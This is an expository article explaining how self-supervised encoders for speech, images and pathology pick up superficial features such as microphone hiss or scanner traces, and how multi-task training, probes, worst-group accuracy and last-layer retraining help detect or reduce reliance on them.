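# Superficial features in learned representations, and training on several objectives as a guard against them

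## Encoders, training objectives and superficial features

An encoder is the part of a neural network that turns an input, such as a sound recording or a photograph, into a list of numbers, called a representation, that the rest of the network uses. Representations save work because someone who wants to recognise speakers, words or moods can train a small classifier on them instead of a large network on raw sound. But an encoder may appear useful because its representations record an accident of the training data, such as the hiss of a particular microphone, that correlates with the right answers only in that data. Researchers call such a property a superficial or spurious feature. They have tried several ways to keep these features out, including training the encoder on multiple tasks at once, in the hope that an accident that helps with one task will not help with the rest.

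### A speech encoder, from training to use

Pascual, Ravanelli and colleagues (2019) introduced PASE, a "problem-agnostic speech encoder", in *Learning Problem-agnostic Speech Representations from Multiple Self-supervised Tasks*. They trained it on recordings of people reading audiobooks, then used its representations for other tasks, namely recognising speakers, their emotions and the words they say.

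Sound reaches a computer as a sequence of air-pressure measurements, thousands per second. The encoder is a function $f$ with many adjustable weights that turns this sequence $x$ into a representation $h = f(x)$. For speech, $h$ is usually one list of numbers for each short slice of time, and a user can average these lists to get a single list for a whole recording.

Before training, the weights are random and $h$ is of little use. Training needs an objective, which consists of a task and a loss. The loss is a number that is large when the network's answers are wrong, and training lowers it by making many small changes to the weights. A small network on top of the encoder, called the head (or worker in the PASE papers), takes $h$ and produces the answers. Training changes the head and encoder together, so the encoder learns to output whatever numbers help its head. Afterwards the engineer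 can discard the head. Mohamed, Lee and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction in *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* between $f$, which stays in use, and the auxiliary module $g$, which exists only to support the training task.

The right answers have to come from somewhere. In supervised training people write them down, recording by recording, which is slow and expensive. A self-supervised objective computes its targets from the data. An engineer can hide a stretch of the recording and have the head fill it in, or cut out two snippets and have the head decide whether they came from the same recording. If $t(x)$ is the target computed from recording $x$, and $L$ the loss, training looks for an $f$ and a $g$ that make

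$$L\big(g(f(x)),\; t(x)\big)$$

small on average over the training recordings. Nobody needs the answers, since whoever set the exercise already had them. Researchers call it a pretext task, and its only product of value is the encoder.

The second stage is transfer to a new, labeled task. The engineer can freeze the encoder, keeping its weights fixed and training only a new classifier on $h$, or fine-tune it, training its weights along with the classifier.

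*What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (Pasad, 2025) describes present-day speech encoders as general-purpose representations by design, and adds that understanding of what they have learned lags behind the growing number of models. Designing for wide reuse also makes it hard to decide what an encoder should leave out. Recognising words requires the content of speech without the voice, as Mohamed and colleagues point out, whereas recognising speakers requires the voice without the content. An encoder meant for both tasks therefore has to keep both kinds of information.

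### Core features, superficial features and shortcuts

A speech recording captures more than words and voice. Lepage and Dehak (2026), in *Self-Supervised Learning for Speaker Recognition*, list noise conditions, room acoustics, the microphone, the transmission system and the compression codec (the program that shrinks the audio file and leaves traces in it). All of these normally stay the same throughout an utterance, as does the speaker's voice. This is a problem for any objective that matches snippets of one recording. According to *A comprehensive study on self-supervised distillation for speaker representation learning* (2022), such methods assume that the speaker is the only thing constant along a sentence, but the recording channel is constant too.

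A core feature for a given task is a property of the input that the task is about and that still predicts the label when the data change. A superficial feature predicts the target in the training data but not in other data. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, define spurious correlations in nearly the same way, as patterns that predict the target in training but are irrelevant to the true labelling rule. In speaker recognition, the shape of the voice is core and the microphone is superficial, even if every reader in the training set had a different microphone and both features identified the reader equally well.

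Whether a feature is superficial depends as much on the data a system will be used on as on its task. An investigator who wants to know which device made a recording would treat the microphone as the core feature and the voice as a distraction. If one actor supplied most of the angry sentences in an emotion data set, that actor's voice is a superficial feature for recognising emotion, but a speaker recogniser should use it. If a company only runs its system on recordings from one studio, a feature that fails outside the studio won't cause it trouble. A claim that an encoder has learned superficial features is therefore incomplete without the task and the data on which those features are supposed to fail.

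The definition uses the word "target" because a superficial feature can matter at either stage. In the first, information about the microphone may help with the pretext task of matching snippets, in which case training encourages the encoder to keep it. In the second, the microphone may correlate with the labels of the new task, for example because the angry and calm sentences were recorded in different sessions. If the encoder kept the microphone information in the first stage, the classifier in the second stage can readily use it.

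A network can use a superficial feature as the basis for a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data and on fresh examples drawn in the same way, but fails when the test data differ systematically from the training data. The intended rule works in all three cases. Many other rules fail even on the training data, and some fit the training data but fail on fresh examples drawn in the same way, which is ordinary overfitting.

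Their toy example shows why ordinary testing cannot separate a shortcut from the intended rule. The task is to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are smaller and always in the other two corners. A classifier can therefore answer correctly by using shape, position or the number of white pixels. All three rules get a perfect score on a test set with the same positions and sizes. The position rule fails if the positions are shuffled, and the pixel-counting rule fails if the sizes are varied. Only a person with a view of what stars and moons are can say beforehand that shape is the intended rule.

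The same thing happens outside toy problems. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had become very good at recognising the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on each hospital's rate of pneumonia. Like the microphone in the speech example, the token comes from how the data was made and has no connection to the disease itself.

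### Useful, present, relied on

Suppose an emotion classifier built on a frozen speech encoder performs well. This shows that the representation is useful, at least for this task and for data like the test data. It does not show whether the representation carries a superficial feature, such as which microphone was used, or whether the classifier relies on that feature. Papers and product claims often conflate these questions, although each needs its own measurement.

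To find out whether a representation carries a feature, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict the feature from the frozen $h$. The simplest probe computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$, which turns weighted sums of the numbers in $h$ into probabilities. High accuracy shows that $h$ contains information about the feature, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how probe results can mislead. A probe that fails may be too weak to extract the information. A very flexible probe can succeed by computing the feature itself, or even by exploiting noise. A usual check is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the original probe. The difference is called selectivity, and when it is small, the original probe's accuracy is weak evidence that $h$ carries the feature.

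A probe can also rely on a shortcut. If each audiobook reader used a single microphone and no two readers shared one, a probe for the microphone could score perfectly by recognizing the reader's voice. Testing whether a representation encodes the microphone therefore requires recordings in which readers and microphones vary independently.

Whether a model relies on a feature in its representation $h$ depends on the classifier on top. For example, $h$ might contain one number $c$ for tension in the voice and another number $s$ for the microphone, and the emotion classifier might compute the score $w_c c + w_s s$. If training has left $w_s$ at zero, the classifier does not rely on the microphone, though a probe could easily identify the microphone from $s$. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that a network may represent both core and spurious features, and that the weights of its last layer determine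 which of them the prediction mainly depends on. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) accordingly measures the quality of a representation by how accurately one can decode the core features from it, regardless of how the original last layer used them. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, warn that networks can encode a property incidentally even when the training task does not need it.

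There are two common ways to test for reliance. The first is to check how the classifier does on cases where the superficial feature points to the wrong label. Waterbirds, a widely used dataset, allows this test. Researchers made its images by pasting birds onto backgrounds. The label is the type of bird (waterbird or landbird) and the superficial feature is the background (water or land), which gives four groups. In the training set that Kirichenko and colleagues describe, 4,555 images have a background that matches the bird and 240 do not. A classifier that used only the background would therefore be right on about 95% of those images but wrong on all the mismatched ones. This failure is easy to miss in average accuracy but shows up in worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. To measure worst-group accuracy, someone must first have thought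 of the background and labelled it.

The second way is to take the feature out of the representation. If $w$ is the direction along which a probe reads a two-valued feature, one replaces $h$ by

$$h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

which removes the component of $h$ along $w$, and checks whether the classifier's output changes. A clear drop in performance is evidence that the classifier was using what has gone. The absence of a drop proves less, Barez and colleagues caution, because the representation may hold the same information a second time in another form. Removal can also be untidy and damage other features on the way.

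A classifier that receives only a frozen $h$ cannot rely on a feature that $h$ does not contain. Removing the microphone information from $h$ is therefore enough to prevent the shortcut, though it may be unnecessary, since a particular classifier might not use that information even if it were present. This no longer holds if the encoder is fine-tuned, because the encoder has access to the raw sound and can learn to encode the microphone again if that helps predict the new labels.

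An engineer who builds a single emotion classifier can accept a representation full of traces of the microphone, as long as the classifier ignores them. Someone who publishes an encoder for others to use has much more reason to check what the representation contains, because they have no control over those users' classifiers or data.

### The consensus claim

Pascual and colleagues proposed training the encoder on several self-supervised objectives at once, each with its own head. In the abstract, they write that the "needed consensus across different tasks" constrains the encoder and helps to minimise the risk of superficial representations. In the introduction, they explain more cautiously that an encoder under several constraints will less often pick up "superficial features of the signal which may be sufficient for the given training data" but which fail once the data become more varied.

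An encoder trained on one objective can rely on any feature sufficient to reduce that loss, such as the characteristics of the microphone. Adding an objective that those characteristics don't help with means the encoder must also capture other information to reduce the second loss. This makes the encoder less likely to rely on superficial features alone, though it can still happen. Pascual and colleagues describe each task as a soft constraint on the representation.

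Training on several objectives guards against superficial features only if two conditions hold. First, the objectives must not all reward the same shortcut. An encoder can keep a shortcut that lowers the loss of every objective, called a shared shortcut, however many heads it has. Second, the encoder must replace the superficial feature rather than keep it and add another. An encoder with plenty of capacity, meaning room for information in its representation, may be able to keep information about the microphone for one head and add information about the voice for another.

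"Consensus" itself has two meanings in this literature. In joint training, the kind that PASE uses, $K$ heads share one encoder and training lowers the average of their losses,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_k\big(g_k(f(x)),\; t_k(x)\big).$$

The consensus is only that a single representation has to be good enough for all the heads. Their outputs cannot agree or disagree, because they are different kinds of thing. One head may have to reconstruct the waveform, for example, while another predicts the pitch.

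Elsewhere, "consensus" means literal agreement. Several predictors estimate the same thing from different views of the same case, such as the sound of a speaker and video of their lips, and the loss includes a term that grows as their predictions diverge. *Multi-View Learning in the Presence of View Disagreement* (2012) describes a family of such methods that train classifiers to maximise their consensus on unlabelled data, for instance by minimising the distance between their outputs. The penalty can also apply to the representations that the predictions are based on. *Supervised Multi-Modal Fission Learning* (2024) counts agreement between them as another form of consensus.

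The microphone's hiss is in the sound but not in the video, so a sound classifier that relied on the hiss would tend to disagree with the lip-reading classifier whenever the hiss misled it, and the penalty for disagreement would increase. Joint training has no such penalty, so a feature that helps one head and is useless to all the others does not increase the loss.

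## How a single objective rewards a shortcut

An encoder trained on a single objective can learn a superficial feature even when training works correctly. The feature lowers the loss, so training strengthens whatever part of the encoder detects it. The encoder tends to learn this feature first because it is often easier to detect than the one the engineer intended. Once the feature has lowered the loss, the weight updates shrink, and the encoder may never learn much else.

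### Many ways to lower one loss

The arithmetic is easiest to follow for contrastive learning, a common kind of self-supervised training. It uses two views of each training example, such as two snippets of one recording or two random crops of one photograph. Given one view, the network has to pick out the other from among views of different examples.

The usual loss for this task is InfoNCE. The encoder's output for each view is a list of numbers scaled to length 1, so the dot product of two lists measures their similarity on a scale from −1 to 1. For a view $x$, its match $x^+$ and $m$ views $x_i^-$ of other examples, the loss is

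$$-\log \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^+)/\tau}}{e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^+)/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{f(x)\cdot f(x_i^-)/\tau}}.$$

The fraction is the probability the network gives to the right match. The engineer chooses the temperature $\tau$, and a low temperature magnifies differences in similarity.

Take 255 other views and a temperature of 0.1. If the encoder's similarities are all equal, the right match gets a probability of 1/256 and the loss is about 5.5. Now suppose that training has brought the similarity to 1 for the match and 0 for all the others. The loss becomes

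$$-\log \frac{e^{10}}{e^{10}+255} \approx -\log \frac{22026}{22281} \approx 0.012.$$

The formula uses only similarities, so the result is the same whichever feature produced the match. If every recording has its own faint hum, an encoder that describes only the hum reaches 0.012, and an encoder that describes the speech cannot do better.

Training changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, which measures how fast the loss falls when the weights or the representation change slightly. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) derived the gradient of this loss in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* The gradient with respect to the matching view's representation has length $(1-p)/\tau$, where $p$ is the probability of the right match. This length is about 10 when all the similarities are equal and about 0.11 in the trained example, nearly ninety times smaller. Once an encoder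 has found the hum, training therefore does very little to make it add the speech.

The example depends on each recording having a unique hum. Suppose the feature is the microphone instead, and 25 of the 255 other recordings come from the same one. An encoder that describes only the microphone gives all 25 a similarity of 1, and the loss stops falling at about 3.3. To lower it further, the encoder has to learn something that separates recordings made with the same microphone. So a trace unique to each file is a more dangerous shortcut for this objective than a property that many files share.

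The loss can also stay high when the encoder has almost nothing left to learn from it. At a temperature of 0.5, a similarity of 1 for matching pairs and 0 for all others gives a loss of about 3.6. The encoder can hardly improve on that, because 256 vectors of length 1 cannot on average be much less similar to each other. A loss close to the lowest value possible at its temperature is therefore a sign of saturation, even if it is far above zero.

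### The watermark experiment

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Flow Encoders*, deliberately added a shortcut to images from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes such as dogs and horses. They put a different 10 by 10 patch of random coloured pixels in the top left corner of each image, then trained an encoder with SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method for images. The loss quickly dropped to almost zero, but it fell much more slowly on the same images without patches.

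For CIFAR-10 they report only these loss curves, which show that the shortcut solved the training task but do not show how it affected the representation. To measure that effect, they used three larger datasets, with a patch covering a ninth of each image, and trained linear probes to classify the object. The accuracy of the SimCLR encoder fell from 70.23% to 10.00% on STL-10, from 31.13% to 0.50% on TinyImageNet and from 15.28% to 0.10% on ImageNet-1K. These datasets have 10, 200 and 1,000 classes, so the probes did no better than guessing.

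The collapse was this large partly because of the set-up. The encoder had only three convolutional layers and one linear layer, and the watermark was a nearly ideal shortcut. The paper also mentions a clean test set when describing its probing procedure. If that means images without watermarks, an encoder that had learned to detect only the watermark would have had no useful signal at test time, which would be enough to produce chance accuracy.

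The same watermark barely changed the accuracy of a masked autoencoder, a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of an image. Its accuracy on STL-10 was 55.49% without watermarks and 56.14% with them. A likely reason is that random pixels in one corner don't help the network fill in the rest of the image. So a shortcut that helps with a matching task may be useless for a reconstruction task. However, the masked autoencoder was almost 15 percentage points less accurate than SimCLR on clean STL-10 images.

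Wang and colleagues' method trains the encoder until the representation of one view contains everything that view could reveal about the other. Its accuracy on STL-10 was also no lower with watermarks (52.21%) than without them (49.80%). The encoder still learned the watermark, but the method kept it from crowding out other features. When they reconstructed images from the representations, SimCLR's yielded only the watermark, while theirs yielded the watermark and a good part of the picture.

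### Why the shortcut tends to come first

If a low loss stops further learning, the feature the encoder learns first matters a great deal. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, studied the order in which a network learns features on Colored-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. The task was to say whether a digit was below five, and in 90% of the images the colour matched the answer. The network learned the colour quickly, and the digit became the dominant feature only later.

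Their explanation is that networks first learn the features that account for the most variation in the raw data. Colour accounted for 25.43% of the variance between images, and the digit group for 16.61%. On this account, an engineer can measure how "easy" a feature is before training, at least when the suspected shortcut has a label.

Noise in the images makes things worse. Li and colleagues analyse a matrix of similarities between training examples, whose main directions guide early learning. Let a feature contribute a pattern of strength $\beta$ to this matrix and let the noise have strength $\sigma$. If $\beta$ is no larger than $\sigma$, the pattern all but disappears from the main directions. If it is larger, the squared overlap between the pattern and the corresponding direction approaches

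$$1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{\beta^2},$$

where 1 would be a perfect copy. A shortcut three times as strong as the noise has an overlap of 0.89, while a core feature only 1.1 times as strong has 0.17. The noise carries no information about the label, but it hides the weaker feature much more than the stronger one. In their experiments, too, adding noise to the images increased the network's reliance on colour.

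Li and colleagues use game theory to model what happens after this early phase. They treat each training example as a player that pushes the weights towards either the colour (the shortcut) or the digit (the core feature). A player's payoff is the fall in its own loss, and the strategy with the higher payoff spreads. The population ends up pushing towards the colour when every update uses the whole training set, and towards the digit when each update uses a small random batch. Roughly, this is because the examples that push towards the digit are a minority of the training set but sometimes make up most of a small batch, and so determine its update.

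This theory assumes a simplified network in which separate groups of neurons handle the core feature and the shortcut, and its tests use labelled toy images instead of a self-supervised objective. The experimental support for the batch-size result is also weaker than it looks. Training in batches of 128 gave a test accuracy of 98.06%, against 97.10% for full-batch training, but colour was as helpful in the test set as in training. Colour alone would have given about 90%, so both networks had learned a good deal about digits. The gradients of individual examples are better evidence. At the end of training, they still separated by colour in the full-batch network, but by digit group in the other. These results give engineers a reason to avoid very large batches of noisy data, but they don't guarantee that doing so will prevent a network from learning the shortcut.

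Unlike the watermark, which was never wrong, the colour in Colored-MNIST was wrong for one image in ten. A network that used only colour therefore still had a substantial loss, which it could reduce by using the digit. This explains why the Colored-MNIST network recovered at all.

### Feature suppression

By 2021, contrastive learning was a leading way to train image encoders. That year, Robinson and colleagues asked whether minimising the loss better would solve the problem. They defined two extremes. An encoder suppresses a feature if its outputs have the same distribution whatever value the feature takes. For example, if an encoder suppresses colour, knowing that an image is red doesn't help predict its representation. An encoder distinguishes a feature if images with different values of it never share a representation.

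They proved that, in an idealised setting, the lowest possible InfoNCE loss is compatible with either extreme. The setting has several features that vary independently and evenly, and an unlimited number of non-matching views. In that limit the loss consists of two terms, apart from constants:

$$\frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)-f(x^+)\rVert^2 \;+\; \mathbb{E}\,\log \mathbb{E}\, e^{f(x^+)\cdot f(x^-)/\tau}.$$

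The loss has two terms. The first is small when matching views have the same representation, and the second is small when the representations of different examples spread out evenly. If two features are each the same in matching views and evenly spread across examples, an encoder can make both terms small by outputting either feature alone and suppressing all the others. Longer training or a better optimiser cannot settle which feature the encoder learns, because the loss is the same for either.

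Robinson and colleagues then trained 33 encoders with different settings on Trifeature, a set of artificial images that vary in colour, shape and texture, with ten values of each. Encoders with a lower contrastive loss tended to represent colour better but shape and texture worse. Among seven encoders trained on photographs with handwritten digits pasted over them, a lower loss went with better recognition of the digits and worse recognition of the objects behind them. These are correlations across encoders that differed in their settings, so they do not prove that reducing the loss made the encoders worse at representing the other features, but they do show that training loss alone is not a sound basis for choosing an encoder.

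Colour was the easy feature, since a linear probe could read it fairly well even from an encoder with random weights. Making the matching task harder, by lowering the temperature or choosing non-matching views that resembled the original, improved the encoder's representation of shape and texture but worsened its representation of colour. A second theorem suggests why. If the original view, its match and all the other views share a feature, that feature doesn't help distinguish the match from the others, and every encoder that minimises the idealised loss suppresses it.

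That result is useful when the unwanted feature is known. If all the recordings in a comparison come from the same microphone, the model cannot use information about the microphone to find the match. But this method requires a record of which microphone made each recording, and it would also remove a core feature that happened to be constant within the comparison.

The remedy that Robinson and colleagues proposed, implicit feature modification, needs no such labels. It makes the task harder by altering the representations themselves. It shifts the match by a distance $\varepsilon$ away from the original view and shifts every other view by $\varepsilon$ towards it, which weakens whatever features the encoder is currently using to tell them apart. In the formula, this amounts to subtracting $\varepsilon$ from the similarity of the match and adding it to all the others. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$,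 the earlier example becomes

$$-\log \frac{e^{9}}{e^{9}+255\,e^{1}} \approx 0.08,$$

about seven times the original loss, and the gradient grows by a similar factor. Training then minimises the average of the ordinary and the altered loss, so the encoder keeps a reason to use the features it already has.

On Trifeature, this improved the representation of colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested. Gains on real images were modest, with accuracy on ImageNet100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, rising from 80.4% to 81.1% at the best setting. On lung scans, the share of variance explained in one measure of breathing capacity rose from 0.566 to 0.615, but results for several other medical outcomes barely changed. The method counteracts suppression but cannot distinguish superficial features from core ones. If the encoder was relying on the speech and not the hum,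 the method would encourage it to learn the hum.

### The lens that gave the answer away

Researchers had run into shortcuts of this kind before contrastive methods became popular for training image encoders. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) cut two neighbouring square patches out of a photograph and trained a network to predict which of eight positions the second occupied relative to the first. They reasoned that a network would need to recognise objects to do this, since placing a cat's ear above its chin requires knowing what cats look like.

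The researchers expected some shortcuts and designed against them. A line or texture that continues from one patch into the next reveals the answer, so they left a gap of half a patch between the two and shifted each patch randomly by up to 7 pixels. The network still learned another shortcut. When the researchers looked up which patches it represented most similarly, some of the matches had nothing in common except their position in the photograph.

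The cause was chromatic aberration. A camera lens bends different colours by slightly different amounts, and in some cameras this shrinks the green part of the image towards the centre relative to the red and blue. This leaves a faint green and magenta fringe whose direction and width depend on its position in the image. A network that detects the fringe can work out where each patch was in the image, and therefore the relative position of two patches, without recognising anything in them.

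To check this, Doersch and colleagues trained a network to predict a patch's absolute coordinates. On the tenth of images where it did best, its error was 0.255, against 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Picking the best tenth makes the network look better than it is, so comparing its error with and without a correction is more informative. The correction removed from each pixel the component of its colour along the axis from magenta to green, just as one removes a probe's direction from a representation. The error on the best tenth rose to 0.321. Much of the information had evidently come from the colour fringe, and the correction may not have removed all of it.

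An alternative fix replaced two of the three colour channels in each patch with noise. Both fixes produced encoders that worked about equally well for detecting objects. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) later preserved more of the colours by blurring only the colour information, which hides the fringes and leaves the brightness sharp. Researchers had to notice the fringes before they could design any of these fixes.

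### Removing shortcuts automatically

In *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020) tried to remove shortcuts without researchers having to notice them first. They define shortcuts as easily learnable features that predict the pretext target and "allow the network to stop learning once found". They reasoned that a feature the encoder can easily use should also be easy for an adversary to find and erase.

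The adversary is a small network, which they call a lens, that edits each image before the encoder receives it. The encoder trains to lower the pretext loss as usual, while the lens trains to raise it. To prevent the lens from simply wiping the image, its own loss includes a penalty for changing pixels:

$$L_{\text{lens}} = -L_{\text{pretext}} + \lambda \sum_i \lVert x_i - \text{lens}(x_i)\rVert^2.$$

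A large $\lambda$ allows only slight edits, so the lens makes the ones that most reduce the encoder's performance. Early in training, those edits are likely to target the shortcut.

They first planted shortcuts in CIFAR-10 images and trained a network on a pretext task, predicting how far each image had been rotated. A small arrow in the corner, or an artificial colour fringe, revealed the orientation. A classifier on the resulting representations recognised the objects in only 17.8% of images with the arrow and 19.3% with the fringe. With the lens, these figures rose to 76.8% and 73.5%, not far below the 81.8% for images without a planted shortcut.

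On ImageNet, with no artificial shortcuts added and the usual hand-made corrections already in place, the gains were about 2 to 4 percentage points across four pretext tasks. In the patch-position task, the lens mostly altered colour fringes at sharp edges, the same problem that Doersch and colleagues had traced by hand. In the rotation task, it covered up text and watermarks. It also altered the eyes, heads and feet of animals, which are easy clues to which way is up but are hardly superficial if the eventual task is to recognise animals.

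To protect useful features that the lens might remove, Minderer and colleagues ran the encoder on both the edited and the original image for their main results and joined the two representations. The shortcut can therefore survive in the joined representation, although, as in the watermark experiment, the encoder learns other features too. An engineer who needs the shortcut gone would have to use the edited image alone and then probe the representation for any remaining trace of it. In the researchers' tests, using only the edited image still beat the ordinary encoder.

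The pixel penalty also limits the method. The penalty is small for erasing a logo but large for shifting the colour of a whole image, and for patch-position prediction the lens could not replace a hand-made step that standardised colours. *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) therefore describes the method as a way to remove local shortcuts, and says it is restricted to self-supervised learning. The lens did not improve SimCLR's accuracy on ImageNet, although it helped on a range of other tasks.

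Minderer and colleagues also compared shortcuts between objectives by recording how heavily the lens edited each image for each task. Images that needed heavy editing for patch-position prediction tended to need it for a jigsaw task too, where the network puts shuffled patches in order. But images that needed heavy editing for the rotation task tended to need little for a task of matching altered copies of an image. They inferred that rotation and matching might work well together in joint training, since what makes one task easy on a given image seldom makes the other easy.

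## Why usefulness does not show that superficial features are gone

Good scores, even on many tasks, do not show whether a representation also carries a superficial feature. Leftover information about a microphone or a camera does not necessarily lower any of these scores, and it can raise them if the test data contain the same accidental correlation as the training data.

Pathology foundation models illustrate the problem. They encode images of stained tissue, are mostly trained by self-supervision, and produce representations that researchers use to detect and classify cancer. One of them, UNI2-h, ranked first of 32 models on THUNDER, a benchmark built from 20 datasets. But it ranked only tenth of 23 on PathoROB, which measures whether a model places an image closer to others of the same tissue or to others from the same hospital. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias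 improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports both rankings.

Adding more test tasks does not help if they all contain the same accidental correlation. The same paper gives the example of The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection of tumour images from more than 140 institutions. Each of its source-site codes stands for one institution and one cancer type. A model that could recover the code from the look of an image could therefore identify the cancer type without using any features of the tumour, and it would be right on any test set from the same collection.

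A higher score on a single task is not a reliable sign that superficial features are gone either. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* compared 306 classifiers for microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair in a tumour, under four simulated changes of staining. The classifiers' ordinary performance had a correlation of −0.28 with their robustness to these changes, so it explained only about 8% of the variation in robustness.

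### The better score can belong to the worse rule

Suppose a company uses 1,000 recordings to test two rules for telling angry speech from calm speech. In 950 of them, as in training, angry sentences were recorded on microphone A and calm ones on microphone B. In the other 50, the microphones were swapped. The first rule uses only the microphone, so it gets the 950 right and the 50 wrong. The second uses only tension in the voice and is right 90% of the time whichever microphone was used, so it gets 855 of the 950 and 45 of the 50 right.

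| Rule | All 1,000 | The 950 matching | The 50 conflicting | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microphone only | 95% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Voice only | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The balanced set has equal numbers of recordings in which the microphone matches the label and in which it conflicts with the label, so the microphone rule does no better than chance on it. Anyone who chose by the overall score would still choose that rule.

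A trained classifier would normally use both features. Let $c$ be $+1$ if the voice suggests anger and $-1$ if it suggests calm, and let $s$ be the same for the microphone. If angry and calm recordings are equally common and the two clues go wrong independently, the best classifier for these data weights each clue by the logarithm of its odds of being right:

$$c\,\ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} + s\,\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.20\,c + 2.94\,s.$$

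The classifier answers "angry" when the weighted sum of the voice and microphone features is positive. The voice has a large weight, but the microphone has a larger one, so the microphone determines the answer whenever the two disagree. The classifier therefore gives exactly the same answers as the microphone-only rule, even though it has learned the core feature, the voice, and uses it.

### Four tests, in order

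An engineer can begin with a probe for the superficial feature, because it needs only the frozen representation and a record of which microphone made each recording. In the example, a probe would read $s$ perfectly. Besides the control with random labels, running the same probe on an encoder with untrained weights is also useful, since Robinson and colleagues found that a probe could read colour fairly well even from an untrained encoder. If the trained encoder does no better, its training has not made the feature easier to read, although a classifier could still use it. The other three tests are for checking whether a particular classifier relies on the feature.

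The next measure is worst-group accuracy, which requires labels for both the task and the feature. Here it clearly distinguishes the two rules, which score 0% and 90%. Its main weakness is the small number of conflicting cases. A classifier that gets 45 of 50 right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 79% to 96%. A low score can also have a cause other than reliance on the superficial feature, such as the angry speakers on microphone B happening to be quieter. Comparing the score with that of a classifier trained on balanced data helps distinguish these explanations.

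Changing the feature while holding everything else fixed tests reliance more directly. If the engineer could switch the microphone in all 1,000 recordings without changing the speech, the combined classifier's answers would all change, while the voice-only rule's answers would stay the same. In practice, the engineer could record each sentence on two microphones at once or edit the recordings afterwards.

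*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* describes in detail PLISM, a pathology dataset made for this purpose. Its makers treated 46 types of tissue with 13 variants of the usual stain and scanned every version on seven machines. Comparisons between scanners use the same slice of tissue. Comparisons between stains use neighbouring slices, which have the same structure but not exactly the same cells, so a small part of any difference may come from the tissue rather than the stain. Edited images have a similar limitation, because the edit can leave traces of its own.

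With pairs like these, comparing the outputs for each item is better than comparing overall scores. The same paper cites a study in which different devices scanned the same slides. The classifiers' AUC stayed largely stable, but their calibration, meaning how well their predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies, shifted with the scanner. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so it depends only on the ranking. If a scanner added 0.1 to every probability, the AUC would stay the same, but patients at 0.45 would move above a treatment threshold of 0.5.

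Gradient-based measures are the easiest to misread. They use the derivative of the classifier's output with respect to a feature, or to each pixel of the image, to measure how much the output depends on it. For the combined classifier above, the derivative of the score with respect to $s$ is 2.94, which is correct. But many people would look at the predicted probability instead. When both clues point to anger, this probability is about 0.994, and its derivative with respect to $s$ is only 0.017. Switching microphones changes $s$ by 2, so going by this derivative, the probability should drop by roughly 0.03. It actually drops from 0.994 to 0.321, which reverses the answer. The estimate is wrong because the curve that converts scores to probabilities is nearly flat where the classifier is confident, and a derivative describes the curve only near one point.

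Gradients have one advantage over the other tests, since nobody needs to name the feature beforehand. A map of the pixels with the largest gradients could reveal a metal token on an X-ray that no one had thought of. The map is less useful for a feature such as stain colour, which is spread over the whole image.

### Retraining only the last layer

If a representation can carry a feature without the classifier relying on it, changing only the classifier should remove the reliance. Kirichenko and colleagues used this idea in a method called deep feature reweighting. The engineer takes a network trained in the ordinary way that has learned the shortcut, and freezes everything except the last layer. The engineer then collects a small dataset in which every combination of label and superficial feature is equally common, and trains a new last layer on it.

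The example shows why this can work. On balanced data the microphone matches the label half the time, so its weight becomes $\ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$ and the score becomes $2.20\,c$. Accuracy on the conflicting recordings rises from 0% to 90%, although the representation has not changed and a probe can still identify the microphone perfectly. Full balance is not necessary here. If the microphone matched the label in 80% of the new data, its weight would be 1.39, too small to outweigh the voice.

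The method works only if ordinary training has already produced good core features, and it apparently had not done so for SimCLR on the watermarked images. The method also requires someone to know what the superficial feature is and label enough examples of it to balance the data.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on realistic medical data. They found that it can improve accuracy on the worst-performing group, but that the resulting model is still susceptible to spurious correlations. This doesn't refute the distinction between carrying a feature and relying on it, but an engineer can't assume that retraining the last layer has removed the reliance, and should repeat the tests on the retrained classifier.

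### Biases that survive fine-tuning

In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) found that although fine-tuning changes the encoder, it often doesn't remove features the new task has no use for. Biases of the original model persisted after fine-tuning in both artificial and natural experiments. This happened with models pre-trained on standard datasets such as ImageNet, and it could happen even when the new task's data had been explicitly de-biased.

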